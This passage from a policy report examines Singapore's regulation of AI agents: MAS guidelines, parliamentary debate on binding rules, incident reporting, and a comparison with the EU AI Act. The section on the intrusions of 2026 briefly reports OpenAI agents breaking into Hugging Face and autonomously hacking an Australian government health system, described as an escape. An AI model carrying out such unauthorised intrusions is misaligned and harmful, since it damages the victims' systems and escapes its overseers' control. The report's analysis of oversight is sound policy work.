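Financial institutions face firmer expectations than other deployers. MAS issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that ended in January. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that boards and senior management should set the institution's appetite for AI risk, provide effective oversight and ensure clear accountability. Institutions also have to manage the risks of AI from outside suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) notes that they remain accountable for AI that a third party develops or operates.

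The guidelines take effect in two stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists 7 October 2027 as the start date for oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for controls over the life cycle of each AI system and for the institution's capabilities. A bank could therefore have a board policy on agents a year before MAS expects it to meet the detailed guidelines for testing or monitoring those agents.

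These MAS guidelines are not law, although Digital Policy Alert describes them as requirements that enter into force. According to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, breaching MAS guidelines is not a criminal offence and carries no civil penalty. But MAS considers how well an institution observes them when it assesses the institution's risk, and can require further measures if dissatisfied. A bank depends on MAS for its licence and deals with it constantly, so it has good reason to comply. The shop has no such supervisor and no similar reason to follow IMDA's framework.

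MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what extra guidance on AI agents in finance would be useful, so more detailed guidance may follow. In November 2026, the government made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI missions for financial services, according to *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (Gan, 2026).

Healthcare also has its own guidelines, which the Ministry of Health has updated. According to the July reply, the government's view is that such documents may not require compliance at first, but they give regulators feedback for later policies. Regulators can therefore use a voluntary guideline to test rules before making them binding.

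### What would trigger regulation

Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked when that trial would end. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, also of the Workers' Party, asked what would turn the framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) did not specify what would prompt that change. It said that uses of agents and the right safeguards were still evolving, and that it would monitor how sectors apply the principles and adjust the framework as necessary.

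The same reply stated that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions to take place without human review". This goes further than the framework, which lists such actions as ones that may need approval. Read literally, the reply's wording would require approval even for the clinic's routine reminders. The difference doesn't matter much while the advice is voluntary, but a law would have to specify whether approval is mandatory.

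In July Alex Yeo of the governing People's Action Party asked what risk factors or thresholds would justify regulation, and whether the government would mandate human oversight of fully automated decisions such as those about employment. MDDI (2026) answered that the government considers how an organisation uses the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. The government will act if those measures are not effective and it can design a suitable response. The ministry cited the election law on manipulated content as an example. It set no thresholds and neither promised nor ruled out mandatory human oversight. When Cai asked in August about moving to mandatory requirements, the ministry referred him to this answer.

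The ministry's test of whether existing measures are effective is reasonable, but it is hard to apply without knowing how often agents cause harm and why. Deployers that follow the voluntary framework don't have to report their failures to IMDA.

### The intrusions of 2026

Two incidents made these questions more urgent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August, Lee Hui Ying, another Member of Parliament, cited reports of OpenAI models carrying out cyber-attacks autonomously when she asked how the government was assessing the threat. It then emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government health system in June. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026) describes this as the first known case of AI hacking a government network.

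According to AsiaOne, OpenAI discovered the Australian breach in August but did not alert the authorities until weeks later. At least three Members of Parliament filed questions about agents for the October sitting, and Alex Yam asked whether developers had to notify Singapore's authorities promptly of such incidents. Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, welcomed developers taking responsibility but said Singapore could not rely on others to warn it of an attack. He said organisations in Singapore were responsible for protecting themselves, especially those that run critical infrastructure.

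Minister Josephine Teo told Parliament that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. This is weak reassurance, because an attack could have happened without anyone having found or reported it yet. OpenAI took about two months to notice what its own agent had done in Australia.

Making IMDA's framework compulsory would not have prevented either intrusion, because OpenAI was running its own agents outside Singapore and the framework is written for organisations that use agents in their business. The incidents are better evidence for strengthening the defences of systems that agents may attack, and for requiring developers to report an escape quickly.

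The government's response in October mostly concerned these two areas. Tan Kiat How said the government will keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting, alongside its wider review of safeguards for high-risk uses and more autonomous agents. On 14 October, AsiaOne reports, IMDA announced a taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts to strengthen telecommunications and media companies against AI-enabled attacks. It expects to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

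In November, during the debate on a registry for agents, Jasmin Lau also outlined Singapore's international plans. AsiaOne reports that Singapore, which will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027, intends to promote international standards and common tools for testing agents across the region. None of these statements gives a date for binding rules on deployers.

### Whether to make the safeguards compulsory

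Supporters of binding rules can point out that voluntary guidance works best on companies that were already careful. A company that skips the safeguards saves money and can release its agent sooner, which puts pressure on competitors to do the same. The people it harms may be outsiders, such as a job applicant or the person who lost the gym place, who had no chance to choose a more careful deployer. Existing laws mostly offer them a remedy after the damage, and only if the law covers that kind of damage and they can prove who caused it.

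In July Teo said the risks from agents were "honestly not completely well understood" and that it would be "quite a long time" before anyone fully appreciated the range of problems. The government's uncertainty is a reason to delay regulation, but waiting until the risks are understood could mean that agents are in wide use for years first.

A rule written too early, however, may require the wrong safeguard. If Parliament had passed a law in January 2026 requiring a person to approve every action an agent took, companies could have complied by having tired employees click "approve" hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's later experiment suggests that most of those employees would have approved a dangerous command too. IMDA was able to revise its advice on approvals in May, four months after the first version. Amending a statute usually takes longer, and companies would meanwhile have spent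 money on a control that did little.

Laws that apply to outcomes also have an advantage over rules about agents, because they don't have to define an agent. IMDA says there is no consensus on a definition. The Personal Data Protection Act doesn't need one, so a company can't escape it by calling its agent a workflow. The election law suggests that the government is willing to legislate once it has identified a specific harm.

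These are good reasons not to write IMDA's technical advice into law. They are much weaker reasons to reject a duty to keep logs of an agent's actions and report serious incidents, because that duty doesn't depend on knowing which safeguard works best. It would also supply the information the ministry needs for its own test. The duty would have costs, especially for small firms, and the government would have to define a serious incident. The government could start with a few high-risk uses, such as agents that make payments or handle medical records, and extend the duty if the reports proved useful.

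### The comparison with the EU

The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on deployers of systems it classifies as high-risk, which include systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must design the system so that those people can override or stop it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Much of this resembles IMDA's advice, but a deployer that breaches its duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

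The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Deployers should therefore check the current timetable. One reason for the proposal was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Singapore's ministry gives much the same reason for waiting.

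A binding law that works by category also leaves some risks uncovered. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk under the Act, but the shop's refund agent probably would not be, even though it could lose $60,000 in a weekend. IMDA's framework covers both agents, but companies don't have to follow it.

### Evidence that organisations use the framework

The feedback and case studies that went into version 1.5 are evidence of interest in the framework. In finance, a consortium of 24 institutions and other firms helped MAS produce a toolkit on AI risk in March 2026. But organisations that comment on a framework do not necessarily follow it, and there appears to be no public count of the organisations that use IMDA's framework or of the measures they have adopted.

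The case studies show that the framework's advice is workable, since some organisations were already doing similar things, but they don't show that the framework changed what anyone did. Some of the work they describe began before the framework existed. The trial of computer-use agents started in August 2025, and GovTech introduced its coding assistants that October. IMDA says it worked with agencies and leading companies to collect current best practices.

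The case studies are also self-selected. IMDA invites organisations to submit examples of how to apply the framework responsibly, and a company whose agent had lost a customer's money would have little reason to volunteer. Case studies written with the companies concerned do not measure whether safeguards reduced harm. To measure that, a company would need to publish how many actions its agent took and how many went wrong, before and after it added a safeguard.

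Business results don't show whether safeguards work. Young reports that Trust Bank, a digital bank in Singapore, achieved a 50% "deflection rate" with its customer-service chatbots, meaning half of customers used self-service instead of reaching a person. The bank also reported single-digit complaints. These results are encouraging for the bank, but a high deflection rate could also come from customers who gave up, and customers can't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

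Suppose the shop found 12 wrong refunds in every 10,000 before it added an account check and 4 afterwards. That would be useful evidence, though a better model introduced in the same month might explain part of the drop. The shop could separate the two effects by adding the check to a random half of its refunds. IMDA could ask for such figures when it next collects case studies, and publish them without company names so that contributors had less reason to hide failures.
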